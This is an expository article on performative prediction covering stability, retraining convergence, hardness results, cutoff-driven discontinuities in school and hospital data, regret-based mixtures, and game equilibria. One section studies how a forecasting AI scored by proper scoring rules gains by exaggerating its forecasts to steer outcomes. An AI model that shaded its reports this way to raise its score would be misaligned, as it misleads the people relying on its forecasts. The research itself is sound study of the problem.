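A model θ is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, meaning that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data D(θ) that it produces. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model would produce different data and might have a lower average loss on that data.

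Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. With squared error, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75% when X = 1, which matches the actual chance. The optimal model forecasts about 83%, and the actual chance is about 77%. Its forecasts are further from the actual probabilities, but they make the coin more predictable, which reduces the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

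The difference can be much larger. Suppose the chance of an event always equals the forecast. Every forecast is then correct, but a forecast of 1/2 has an expected squared error of 1/4, the highest possible here, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have no error. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a predictor can pass every bounded calibration test and still have the highest performative risk of all the models compared.

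### The retraining theorem

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem uses three constants:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε·‖θ − θ′‖. The distance is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is β-smooth if its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β times the change in the data point z, and likewise for a change in θ.
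- The loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of θ, it curves upward at least as much as (γ/2)·‖θ‖².

Under these assumptions,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)·‖θ − θ′‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, G is a contraction, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

To see where the ratio comes from, suppose the minimum is not on the boundary of Θ, so the gradient of the average loss on D(θ) is zero at G(θ). Deploying θ′ instead of θ moves the data by at most ε·‖θ − θ′‖, which changes the gradient at G(θ) by at most βε·‖θ − θ′‖. Because the curvature is at least γ, G(θ) is at most (εβ/γ)·‖θ − θ′‖ from the new minimum, G(θ′).

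Stable and optimal models are also close together if the response is weak. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L times the change in the data, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. This bound holds even if the ratio is 1 or more.

### A fixed point that retraining never reaches

Philosophers of science often use the example of a wheat forecast. If growers expect a low price, they plant less wheat, and the price rises. Let the price after a forecast of x dollars be ax + b, and let the loss be the squared error. Then ε = |a| and β = γ = 2, so the ratio is |a|. Retraining means publishing the last price as the next forecast.

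Unless a = 1, exactly one forecast is correct, b/(1 − a), and each round of retraining multiplies the current forecast's distance from it by |a|. In the three cases below, the correct forecast is $6 and the first forecast is $8.

| a | b | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 9 | 5, 6.50, 5.75, … |
| −1 | 12 | 4, 8, 4, … |
| −2 | 18 | 2, 14, … |

Retraining converges when a is between −1 and 1. At −1 the forecasts cycle, and at −2 the error doubles with each retraining. If prices have to stay between $0 and $12, the forecasts at −2 end up alternating between those limits, even though the response is still continuous and a forecast of $6 would still be correct.

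Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, explained this distinction to the philosopher Roger Buck, who thought their theorem required a series of corrected forecasts to converge. They called this a tempting mistake. The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, and a forecaster who knows R can solve for it directly.

Perdomo and colleagues similarly prove that a stable model exists if Θ is compact, the loss is continuous and convex, and D is ε-sensitive for some ε, however large. This follows from Kakutani's theorem, because convexity of the loss makes the set of best models for D(θ) convex, and continuity gives the map from θ to this set a closed graph. The loss doesn't have to be strongly convex, so several models can tie for best.

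Without strong convexity, retraining can fail even if the response is extremely weak. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, θ is between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is yθ. The only stable model is 0. If the current θ is even slightly positive, the outcome is positive and the best model is −1. The outcome then becomes negative, the best model is 1, and the cycle continues forever. The distribution map is smooth, but the best model jumps from 1 to −1 as the current θ crosses 0. At 0, every model has the same loss, so retraining can stay there, but it never reaches 0 from any other starting point.

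In the wheat example, a smaller update can solve the problem. When a = −1, moving halfway from the last forecast to the last price takes the forecast from $8 straight to $6. When a = −2, moving a third of the way does the same. Repeated gradient descent, which Perdomo and colleagues also study, takes partial steps like these. Partial steps cannot help when a is above 1, because the price is further from $6 than the forecast was, on the same side, so any step toward the price increases the error.

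### Hardness above a ratio of 1

With a single bounded parameter and a continuous response, bisection can find a stable point even if retraining can't. With many parameters, there may be no efficient method. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard once the ratio εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a margin proportional to the required precision.

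A model is δ-stable if, judging by the gradient of the loss on its own data, moving to any other model would improve the loss by at most δ. If each parameter is between 0 and 1, finding a δ-stable model is PPAD-hard at a ratio of about 1 + 68δ for small δ. This holds even for squared error and a linear response, as in the wheat example but with many prices that influence each other. The problem becomes tractable when the ratio is closer to 1. Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient even at very high precision if the ratio exceeds 1 by an amount of order δ⁴ or less. An algorithm by Diakonikolas allows an excess of order δ, but its running time grows as a power of 1/δ.

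The proof disguises a hard fixed-point problem as a mild one. Take any Lipschitz map T of the cube into itself, with constant L, and let the outcome after deploying x be

g(x) = x + λ·(T(x) − x)

for a small positive λ. With squared error, retraining replaces x with g(x). The fixed points of g are those of T, but the Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1 + λL, which can be as close to 1 as desired. However, the difference between x and g(x) is only λ times the difference between x and T(x). A solver therefore has to find a more precise fixed point of g to get a useful one of T, which is why the margin depends on δ.

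Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any method that learns about the response only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case, whether or not PPAD-hard problems are easy. A developer can increase γ by penalizing large parameters, which may bring the ratio below 1. But the penalty changes the training objective, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may eliminate the stable models that were worth finding.

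### Classification and neural networks

The existence result requires a convex loss, and the zero-one loss, which counts a classifier's mistakes, is not convex. With this loss, a stable classifier may not exist even if the distribution map is Lipschitz with a tiny constant.

Suppose a spam filter blocks every message with a score of at least θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The score is a bad one, and gives all spam 1/3 and all legitimate messages 2/3. A more permissive filter attracts more spam, so the share of spam is 1/2 + s·(θ − 1/2) for some small positive s. There are three cases:

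- If θ is at most 1/3, the filter blocks everything. Less than half of the messages are spam, so it would be better to block nothing.
- If θ is above 2/3, the filter blocks nothing. More than half of the messages are spam, so it would be better to block everything.
- If θ is in between, the filter blocks the legitimate messages and lets the spam through, so it is always wrong.

No θ is stable, however small s is. When spam makes up exactly half of the messages, blocking everything and blocking nothing are equally good, but every θ between them is worse. The set of best thresholds therefore has a gap in the middle, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

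The loss of a neural network is usually not convex in its parameters either, but it is often convex in the network's predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, use this to prove convergence under different conditions. They assume that the data depend on the predictions and not on the parameters behind them. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the predictions, with a gradient of at most M. The distribution map must satisfy

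χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε·‖f − f′‖²,

where ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between two models' predictions on the original data. The χ² divergence on the left averages the squared relative difference between two probability densities. Another constant, C, limits how much larger ‖f − f′‖² can be than the same average on the data that some deployed model produces. If √(Cε)·M/γ is below 1 and the set of available prediction functions is convex, retraining converges to a unique stable classifier.

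Networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex set of functions, because representing the average of two networks' predictions may require a larger network. In that case Mofakhami and colleagues prove only that retraining gets close to a stable classifier. The condition on D is also stricter than before. The χ² divergence is finite only if the two distributions allow the same outcomes. In the wheat example, each forecast leads to a different definite price unless a is 0, so the condition fails for every other a. The condition can hold when the response is random. In one of their examples, a social media platform rejects posts with a probability that depends on the classifier's prediction, and users edit and resubmit the rejected posts.

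### Scoring a forecaster who affects the outcome

A developer who keeps retraining a model reacts to past data, but a forecaster who knows how people will respond can choose a forecast for its effects. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study this problem for AI systems that only make forecasts, which some researchers have proposed as a safer alternative to systems that pursue goals on their own. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if reporting one's true belief always gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. These definitions assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate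 Performative Predictions* (2025) notes.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, but a published forecast moves the chance a quarter of the way toward the forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls this kind of response "drift". Only a forecast of 70% is accurate, and its expected squared error is 0.21. A forecast of 80% raises the chance to 72.5% and has an expected squared error of 0.205, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the chance moves halfway toward the forecast, a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected squared error, although the event then has only an 85% chance.

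For two outcomes, a short calculation shows how the error depends on the slope of the response. Let f(x) be the chance of the event after a forecast x, and let H(x) be the expected score for forecasting x when the chance really is x. For a smooth proper scoring rule, the expected score for forecasting x when the chance is q is H(x) + H′(x)·(q − x). Setting q = f(x) and the derivative to zero gives

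x − f(x) = f′(x)·H′(x)/H″(x).

This holds for the best forecast if it is strictly between 0 and 1. For squared error, H′/H″ is x − 1/2, so a slope of 1/4 and a forecast of 80% give the error of 7.5 percentage points in the example. A steeper response allows a larger error. At a jump, f has no slope, so the formula does not apply.

A slope below 1 guarantees a unique accurate forecast, but that forecast is not always the best one to report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, some response with a Lipschitz constant below 1 makes that forecast the only accurate one but gives another forecast a higher score. In their 948 completed simulations with five outcomes and random linear responses, the highest-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities.

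With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if f has a known Lipschitz constant L. If H′(x) = e^(Kx), then H′/H″ is 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most L/K. But the penalty for misreporting then varies enormously. Limiting the error to one percentage point when L = 1 requires K = 100, and a small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 17 million times as much when the chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has this problem in some form. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses with a given Lipschitz constant.

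Their alternative is to reward stability. The forecaster treats the current chance f(x) as given and reports the forecast that scores best against it, which for a strictly proper rule is f(x) itself. Only an accurate forecast is stable under this procedure. If several forecasts are accurate, the starting point can determine which one the forecaster reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case where a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers withdraw their money if they think a run is likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. The slope of the response is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Repeated updating therefore leads to 10% from any start below 60%, and to 90% from any start above it.

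## Performative stability when decisions use a cutoff

The retraining theorem assumes that a small change in a model causes only a small change in the data. But schools and hospitals often act on a cutoff, so two almost identical predictions can lead to different treatment and outcomes.

### Jumps in school and hospital data

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to estimate the student's chance of graduating on time. The system applied cutoffs to this estimate to assign each student a risk category. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared students just on either side of a cutoff. These students should otherwise be alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff measures the effect of the category.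 The paper estimated that the high-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%.

Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin as a case of a discontinuous response, but the data are also compatible with no jump. Perhaps the label often did little to change what schools did. The department recommended, but did not require, that schools attend to high-risk students first, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded how schools responded to the scores.

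Evidence from a hospital is somewhat stronger. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied a risk score from 0 to 100 that Stanford Hospital recalculated every 15 minutes for each patient. When the score reached 65, an alert told the patient's nurse and doctor to discuss the case. The share of patients who needed an emergency team, intensive care or resuscitation was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the cutoff than just below it (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). Before the hospital introduced the alerts, this share did not change significantly at 65.

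However, the interval includes zero when the comparison extends to patients more than 9 points from the cutoff. The score was also designed to predict a slightly broader outcome that includes death. For that outcome, the estimated fall was 7.0 points, with an interval from a fall of 16.6 to a rise of 2.6.

Even a small jump in outcomes at the cutoff can leave some people without an accurate forecast. Suppose a school helps every student with a forecast of 80% or lower, and help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating. If a student's chance is 78% without help and 83% with it, no forecast is accurate. If the forecast is 83%, the school doesn't help and the chance is 78%, but if the forecast is 78%, the school helps and the chance rises to 83%. For a student whose chance without help is 70%, a forecast of 75% is accurate, and for one at 90%, a forecast of 90% is. Only students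 whose chance without help is between 75% and 80% have no accurate forecast, and for each of them some forecast is within about 2.5 points of the actual chance.

The direction of the jump matters too. In both the school and the hospital, a worrying prediction leads to help that makes the prediction less likely to come true. If crossing the cutoff instead moved the outcome in the same direction as the forecast, and the response were otherwise continuous, a single forecast between 0 and 1 could always be accurate.

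A cutoff for individuals doesn't always make the distribution map D discontinuous, because D describes the whole population. If scores are spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few people across the cutoff, so the data change only slightly. But D can jump at a model that puts a sizable group exactly at the cutoff, such as one that gives everyone that score.

### Retraining without a stable model

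In the earlier school example, the model is a single forecast θ, and the outcome z is 1 if θ ≤ 1/2 and 0 otherwise. With squared error as the loss, no model is stable, and repeatedly retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The loss is smooth and strongly convex, as the retraining theorem requires, so the only assumption that fails is the one about D, which jumps at θ = 1/2.

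If the developer instead retrains on all the data so far, the new model is the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 1/2, the models are

1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, …

The models converge to 1/2, which is not stable either. But they alternate between exactly 1/2 and slightly above it, and a mixture of such models is nearly stable. The best fixed model beats the equal mixture of all the models so far by 0.119 after 10 rounds, 0.018 after 100 and 0.0024 after 1,000.

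### Regret

Online learning explains why this works. In each round t, an algorithm chooses a model θₜ and then learns the loss function ℓₜ for that round. Its regret after n rounds is

ℓ₁(θ₁) + … + ℓₙ(θₙ) − min over θ of (ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)),

the difference between its total loss and that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its regret is at most some R(n), where R(n)/n tends to 0, even if an opponent chooses each loss function after seeing θₜ.

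In February 2026, Farina and Perdomo proved the following:

Suppose a deterministic no-regret algorithm deploys models θ₁, …, θₙ in turn, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying θ. In round t, a data point zₜ is drawn from D(θₜ), and the algorithm's loss function is ℓₜ(θ) = ℓ(zₜ; θ), where ℓ is bounded. Let R(n) be the algorithm's regret bound over n rounds. Then, averaged over the draws of the data, the uniform mixture of θ₁, …, θₙ has a loss at most R(n)/n higher than that of any fixed model on the data the mixture produces. This holds for every distribution map D, including discontinuous ones.

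To prove it, fix an alternative model θ′ and let

Xₜ = ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ′),

which is how much better θ′ would have done in round t. The regret guarantee says that X₁ + … + Xₙ is at most R(n), whatever the data turn out to be. Now consider the moment just before the draw of zₜ. The algorithm is deterministic, so the past fixes θₜ, and zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ). The average of Xₜ over this draw is therefore the loss of θₜ minus the loss of θ′, both on D(θₜ). Averaging these differences over the n rounds gives the loss of the uniform mixture minus the loss of θ′ on the mixture's data. On average over all the draws, this is at most R(n)/n.

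The proof never compares the data from different models, so D can be discontinuous anywhere. Each loss function depends on the model just deployed, but a no-regret guarantee holds even with this dependence.

Known regret bounds then give rates. In the table below, G is the largest possible gradient of the loss, w is the width of the set of models Θ, and k is the number of parameters.

| Algorithm | Loss | Bound on R(n)/n |
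|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data so far | γ-strongly convex | G²(ln n + 1)/(2γn) |
| Gradient descent | γ-strongly convex | G²(ln n + 1)/(2γn) |
| Gradient descent | convex | 3Gw/(2√n) |
| Online Newton step | α-exp-concave | 2(1/α + Gw)·k·ln n/n |

Exp-concavity is a weaker curvature condition than strong convexity. The usual squared and logarithmic losses for models with several features are exp-concave but not strongly convex at every data point.

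These bounds hold on average over the data. Farina and Perdomo also prove a bound that holds with high probability for a single run if the loss is Lipschitz, but it includes a sampling error of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. They leave open whether the faster rate is also possible for a single run.

Retraining on only the latest data has no such guarantee. In the example, it produces an equal mixture of 0 and 1, whose gap stays at 3/4 however long the process continues. An equal mixture of 1/2 and 1/2 + d, for a small positive d, has average loss

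(1/2)·(1/4) + (1/2)·(1/2 + d)² = 1/4 + d/2 + d²/2.

Half of its outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so the best fixed model is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. The gap is therefore d/2 + d²/2, which can be as small as desired. The minimax theorem already implied that such mixtures exist, and the regret theorem shows that ordinary learning algorithms find them.

The same proof works if the data depend on every model deployed so far, as when a music service's past recommendations shape its listeners' tastes. The conclusion is still that no fixed model would have had a much lower loss on the data the sequence produced, but this means less because deploying a fixed model from the start might have produced very different data.

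### Finding a mixture with few deployments

A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo showed that about k·log(1/δ) deployments are enough to find a mixture with a gap of at most δ, ignoring smaller factors. The no-regret approach needs a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/δ.

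The method measures S(θ), the average gradient of the loss at θ on the data that θ produces. Because the loss is convex, an alternative θ′ can beat θ on these data by at most S(θ)·(θ − θ′). Alternatives for which this bound is zero or negative cannot beat θ, and they fill one side of a plane through θ. The developer cuts that side away and deploys the next model from inside the remaining region. Eventually the region is so small that, for every alternative, at least one deployed model loses to it by no more than about δ on the data that the deployed model produces. The minimax theorem then guarantees that some weighting of the deployed models loses to every alternative by no more than about δ on average, and the developer can compute the weights without further deployments.

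With one parameter, this amounts to bisection. In the school example, the developer first deploys 1/2 and sees the outcome 1, which rules out the alternatives below 1/2. Deploying 3/4 gives the outcome 0, which rules out the alternatives above 3/4. The next models are 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2 from above. After 20 deployments, an equal mixture of 1/2 and the latest model has a gap of about 5 in 10 million. Retraining on all past data and mixing all the models equally would take about 10 million deployments to reach a gap that small.

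No method can do much better in general. Farina and Perdomo prove that, for δ below about 1/k, some responses require on the order of k·log(1/δ) or 1/δ² deployments, whichever is smaller, even if the algorithm is randomized. They construct a response in which deploying θ reveals only the value and slope of a hidden convex function at θ. If a mixture has a gap of at most δ, the function's value at the mixture's mean is within δ of the function's minimum. Finding a stable mixture is therefore at least as hard as minimizing the function from these measurements, and earlier work had shown how many measurements that requires.

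### Collapsing a mixture into its mean

If the response is smooth and weak enough, the developer doesn't need to keep randomizing. Retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε, β and γ are the constants from the retraining theorem. Farina and Perdomo show that if this ratio is at most 1, the developer can replace a suitable mixture of models with their mean, which is stable to the same precision.

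"Suitable" requires slightly more than a small gap. In one example, models θ range from 0 to 1, the outcome is 2θ/3, and the loss is half the squared error. The ratio is 2/3, and the only stable model is 0. A mixture with weight 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 1 has an average loss of (3/4)·(1/2)·(1/3)² = 1/24. The best fixed model for the mixture's data is 1/2, which also has a loss of 1/24, so the mixture is exactly stable. But its mean, 3/4, is not stable because it produces the outcome 1/2.

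The stronger condition requires the average of S(θ)·(θ − θ′) over the mixture to be at most δ for every alternative θ′. Because the loss is convex, this average is at least the amount by which θ′ beats the mixture. In the example, the average is 1/4 for θ′ = 0, so the mixture fails the condition. The method that repeatedly cuts away alternatives produces mixtures that meet it, given enough data from each deployment.

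For such a mixture, the gap of the mean is at most

δ + ((εβ − γ)/2)·V,

where V is the sum of two average squared distances, from the mixture's models to their mean and from the same models to the best model for the mean's data. The term with εβ is the cost of replacing the data of the separate models with the data of their mean. The term with γ is what the curvature of the loss gains. When εβ/γ is at most 1, the gain covers the cost. This includes a ratio of exactly 1, where no method was previously known to find a stable model from a finite amount of data.

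With a cutoff, we can't always replace a mixture of models with its mean and keep the gap small. For example, the equal mixture of 1/2 and 1/2 + d has mean 1/2 + d/2. This mean is above the cutoff, so the outcome is always 0. The mean's loss is then slightly above 1/4, while the fixed model 0 would have no loss on the same data. The mean's gap is therefore more than 1/4, however small the mixture's gap is.

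### After the draw

In a stable mixture, people respond to the model that the developer has drawn. Farina and Perdomo make this explicit for Wisconsin, where each student would react to the prediction made about them. The definition of stability compares the mixture only with a single alternative chosen without knowing the draw, so there may be a much better alternative once the draw is known.

In the school example, a draw of 1/2 always leads to the outcome 1, and a draw of 1/2 + d always leads to 0. Replacing the first forecast with 1 and the second with 0 would give no loss on these data, compared with about 1/4 for the mixture. If the developer pools the data from both models, they will find almost nothing to gain from a different fixed model. If they separate the data by model, they will find a large apparent improvement in each half, but deploying either of the improved models would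 change the outcomes again.

The mixture works like a lottery for the students. Their forecasts are almost identical, but only about half of them get help.

An advantage of this weaker kind of stability is that people can see the drawn model before they act, because D may depend on that model in any way. A forecaster who has to be calibrated in the ordinary sense must keep the draw hidden until people have acted.

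### Which tests a forecaster can pass

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo concludes that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence them. No single forecast is accurate in the school example, so whether this conclusion is true depends on what "accurately" means.

Perdomo considers a forecaster who sees a person's features x and draws a forecast p. The outcome y may depend on x and p in any way, but the forecast doesn't affect the features. A test is a function c(x, p), and the forecaster passes it to within δ if the average of c(x, p)·(y − p) is between −δ and δ. A forecaster who passes every test in a collection is performatively multicalibrated for that collection. The constant test c = 1 only requires the average forecast to match the average outcome. A test that is 1 for students at one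 school and 0 for everyone else requires the same match among that school's students.

Perdomo's theorem starts with a deterministic algorithm that passes the tests on every possible sequence of features and outcomes. After running it for n rounds, the forecaster picks one of the n resulting prediction rules at random for each new person. The proof is similar to the one for regret, and the response can again be discontinuous. Up to a sampling error, the result therefore covers exactly those collections of tests for which such an algorithm exists. These include any finite list of bounded tests that are continuous in p, because defensive forecasting can pass them. The tests can be discontinuous in x, so tests for particular schools are allowed. With ten tests bounded by 1 and a million rounds, all the errors are below about 0.014 with 99% probability.

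Accuracy in this sense is impossible with a sharp test at the cutoff. In the school example, let one test be 1 for forecasts up to 1/2 and 0 above, and let the other be the reverse. If q is the probability of a forecast up to 1/2, the error on the first test is at least q/2, because the outcome is 1 after such a forecast. The error on the second is at least (1 − q)/2 in size, because the outcome is 0 after a higher forecast. These bounds add up to 1/2, so at least one error must be 1/4 or more in size. This holds for every distribution over forecasts, so randomizing doesn't help. For the equal mixture of 1/2 and 1/2 + d, the errors are 1/4 and −(1/4 + d/2). They nearly cancel when d is small, so the constant test doesn't detect them.

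If d is small enough, a continuous test gives both forecasts almost the same weight, so the errors nearly cancel here too. If c has absolute value at most 1 and changes by at most K times the change in the forecast, the error is at most Kd/4 + d/2. But someone who already knows d can choose a continuous test that falls from 1 to 0 between 1/2 and 1/2 + d, which makes the error 1/4 again. So a mixture can pass any finite list of continuous tests chosen in advance, or all tests with a common limit on their steepness, but no mixture passes every bounded continuous test at once.

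Stability needs only mild tests, which is why it survives the cutoff. For any fixed prediction rule h, a little algebra gives

(p − y)² − (h(x) − y)² = 2(p − h(x))·(p − y) − (p − h(x))².

The last term can only help the forecaster, so if the averages of p·(p − y) and h(x)·(p − y) are both close to zero, the rule h can't have a much lower squared error than the forecaster. The corresponding tests, c = p and c = h(x), are both continuous in p. Perdomo uses an equivalent pair to prove that multicalibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome are performatively stable. A rule would have to depend on the forecast, not just on x, to beat the forecaster by treating 1/2 and 1/2 + d differently.

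### Stable predictions that are poor predictions

A prediction can be stable or calibrated even when a different forecast would have made the outcome much easier to predict. Perdomo gives an example in which an event has a chance of p + 0.01 after a forecast p up to 1/2, and p − 0.01 after a higher one. No forecast is exactly right, but choosing between 1/2 and 1/2 + d with equal probability passes any given continuous test if d is small enough. Even the sharp test at the cutoff gives an error of only about 0.005, because the jump is small. However, the mixture's expected squared error is about 0.25, close to the maximum for any forecast in this example. Forecasting 0 would make the chance 1% and forecasting 1 would make it 99%, so either forecast would have an expected squared error of only 0.01.

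Nor is a jump needed for stability to go wrong. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, let the outcome be z = εθ and the loss be −βθz + (γ/2)θ². A model's loss on its own data is then

(γ/2 − εβ)·θ².

Unless εβ = γ, the only stable model is 0. If εβ/γ is above 1/2, the coefficient is negative, so 0 has the highest loss of all the models. If the ratio is between 1/2 and 1, retraining converges to 0.

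For example, let β = γ = 1 and ε = 3/4, with θ between −10 and 10. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 3/4. Starting from θ = 10, the loss rises from −25 to about −14, then to about −8, and approaches 0. Each update lowers the loss on the data that the previous model produced, but the loss on the data that the new model produces is higher than before. With a wider range of θ, the gap in loss between the stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

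Accurate predictions may also do little to help the people they concern. In Wisconsin, nearly 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk, so the scores sorted students well. But Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue that choosing whom to help using only information about schools and districts would have raised graduation rates at least as much. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

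In the school example, squared error doesn't measure how many students graduate. If every forecast is exactly 1/2, everyone gets help and graduates, and the loss is 1/4. If the forecasts are an equal mixture of 1/2 and 1/2 + d, the loss is about the same, but only half of the students graduate. Perdomo notes that a developer can choose a loss that rewards the outcome itself, such as −y. But the loss on any given data is then the same for every model, so every model is stable, including one that helps no students. To prefer the model that helps them, the developer has to compare the outcomes that different models would produce.

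## Game equilibria with discontinuous payoffs

Performative prediction involves one developer and a population that reacts to the model, while in a game every player reacts to every other. A player's best reply is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the others do, and it often changes abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. Even so, John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players can randomize.

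### Why finite games always have an equilibrium

In Matching Pennies, the first player's best reply jumps from tails to heads when the second player's probability of heads passes 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, so the set of best replies is convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires. The game has this property without any added assumption about ties.

Nash applied the theorem to the map from the players' mixed strategies to their best replies. The strategies form a compact, convex set, because each is a finite list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Expected payoffs are sums of products of these numbers, so they are continuous whatever the payoffs are, and this gives the map a closed graph.

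In 1951 Nash gave another proof that equilibria exist, using Brouwer's theorem. Each player adds to each action's probability the payoff gain, if any, from switching to that action, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, rather than jumping to a best reply. This map is continuous and its fixed points are exactly the equilibria, so the smoothing neither adds nor removes any.

Without randomization, many games have no equilibrium. If two players have two actions each and the payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution, there is a 1/8 chance that the best replies form a cycle, as in Matching Pennies, which leaves no equilibrium. K. Goldberg, A. J. Goldman and M. Newman showed in 1968 that the probability of having no equilibrium without randomization rises toward 1/e, or about 37%, as both players get more actions.

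### A game that mixing does not solve

When players have infinitely many actions, a game may have no equilibrium even if they can randomize. For example, there is no equilibrium if two players each name a whole number, with no upper limit, and the higher number wins, because against any distribution a player can name a number that almost certainly wins. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a mixed equilibrium exists if the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe showed that a game with compact action sets can lack an equilibrium if its payoffs are discontinuous.

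Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, review their example. One player chooses x and the other chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The first player wants to maximize the payoff K and the second wants to minimize it, where

K(x, y) = −1 if x < y < x + 1/2, K(x, y) = 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2, and K(x, y) = 1 otherwise.

The minimizer wins by choosing the higher number, but only if the lead is less than 1/2.

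The maximizer can guarantee an average payoff of 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If y is strictly between 0 and 1/2, the average is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3. If y = 1, it is 1/3 + 0 = 1/3, and any other y gives the maximizer more.

No strategy guarantees the maximizer an average payoff above 1/3. Let a be the probability that the maximizer's number is below 1/2. If the minimizer replies with y = 1, the average payoff is at most a. If the minimizer replies with a y just below 1/2, the average payoff is about 1 − 2a, because almost all of the maximizer's numbers below 1/2 are also below y. The smaller of a and 1 − 2a is at most 1/3.

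The minimizer can keep the average payoff to at most 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The maximizer's best replies are then 0, 1 and any number strictly between 1/4 and 1/2, each of which gives exactly 3/7.

The minimizer cannot do better against a maximizer who knows the distribution of y. Suppose the maximizer replies with 0, a number just below 1/2, or 1, with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. If the middle number is close enough to 1/2, the average payoff is as close to 3/7 as desired, or higher:

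| y | Average payoff in the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5/7 |
| between 0 and 1/2 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 3/7 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | 5/7 |
| 1 | 3/7 |

In both arguments, the replying player picks a number just below 1/2, closer to 1/2 than nearly all of the opponent's numbers below it. The players cannot both do this. The maximizer can guarantee only 1/3 and the minimizer can guarantee only 3/7, so the game has no value and no equilibrium. For any pair of strategies, the amounts the two players could gain by switching add up to at least 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, so one of them can always gain at least 1/21. This also rules out close approximations to an equilibrium.

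Mixing worked better for performative stability than it does here because the loss was continuous in the fixed alternative, so only one side of the minimax problem was discontinuous. In these games, the payoff is discontinuous in both players' choices.

Aspect and Ewerhart also restrict both players to multiples of 1/n, which makes the game finite and gives it a value. If n is even and at least 4, the value is 2/5. If n is odd and at least 5, no grid points lie on the line y = x + 1/2, and the value is 3/7. Three ways of restoring the missing ties give values of 2/5, 1/3 and 1/2, the last of which is outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7. These values stay the same however fine the grid is. Someone who solved the game on finer and finer grids could therefore keep getting the same answer and still learn little about the original game.

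### Prices and bids

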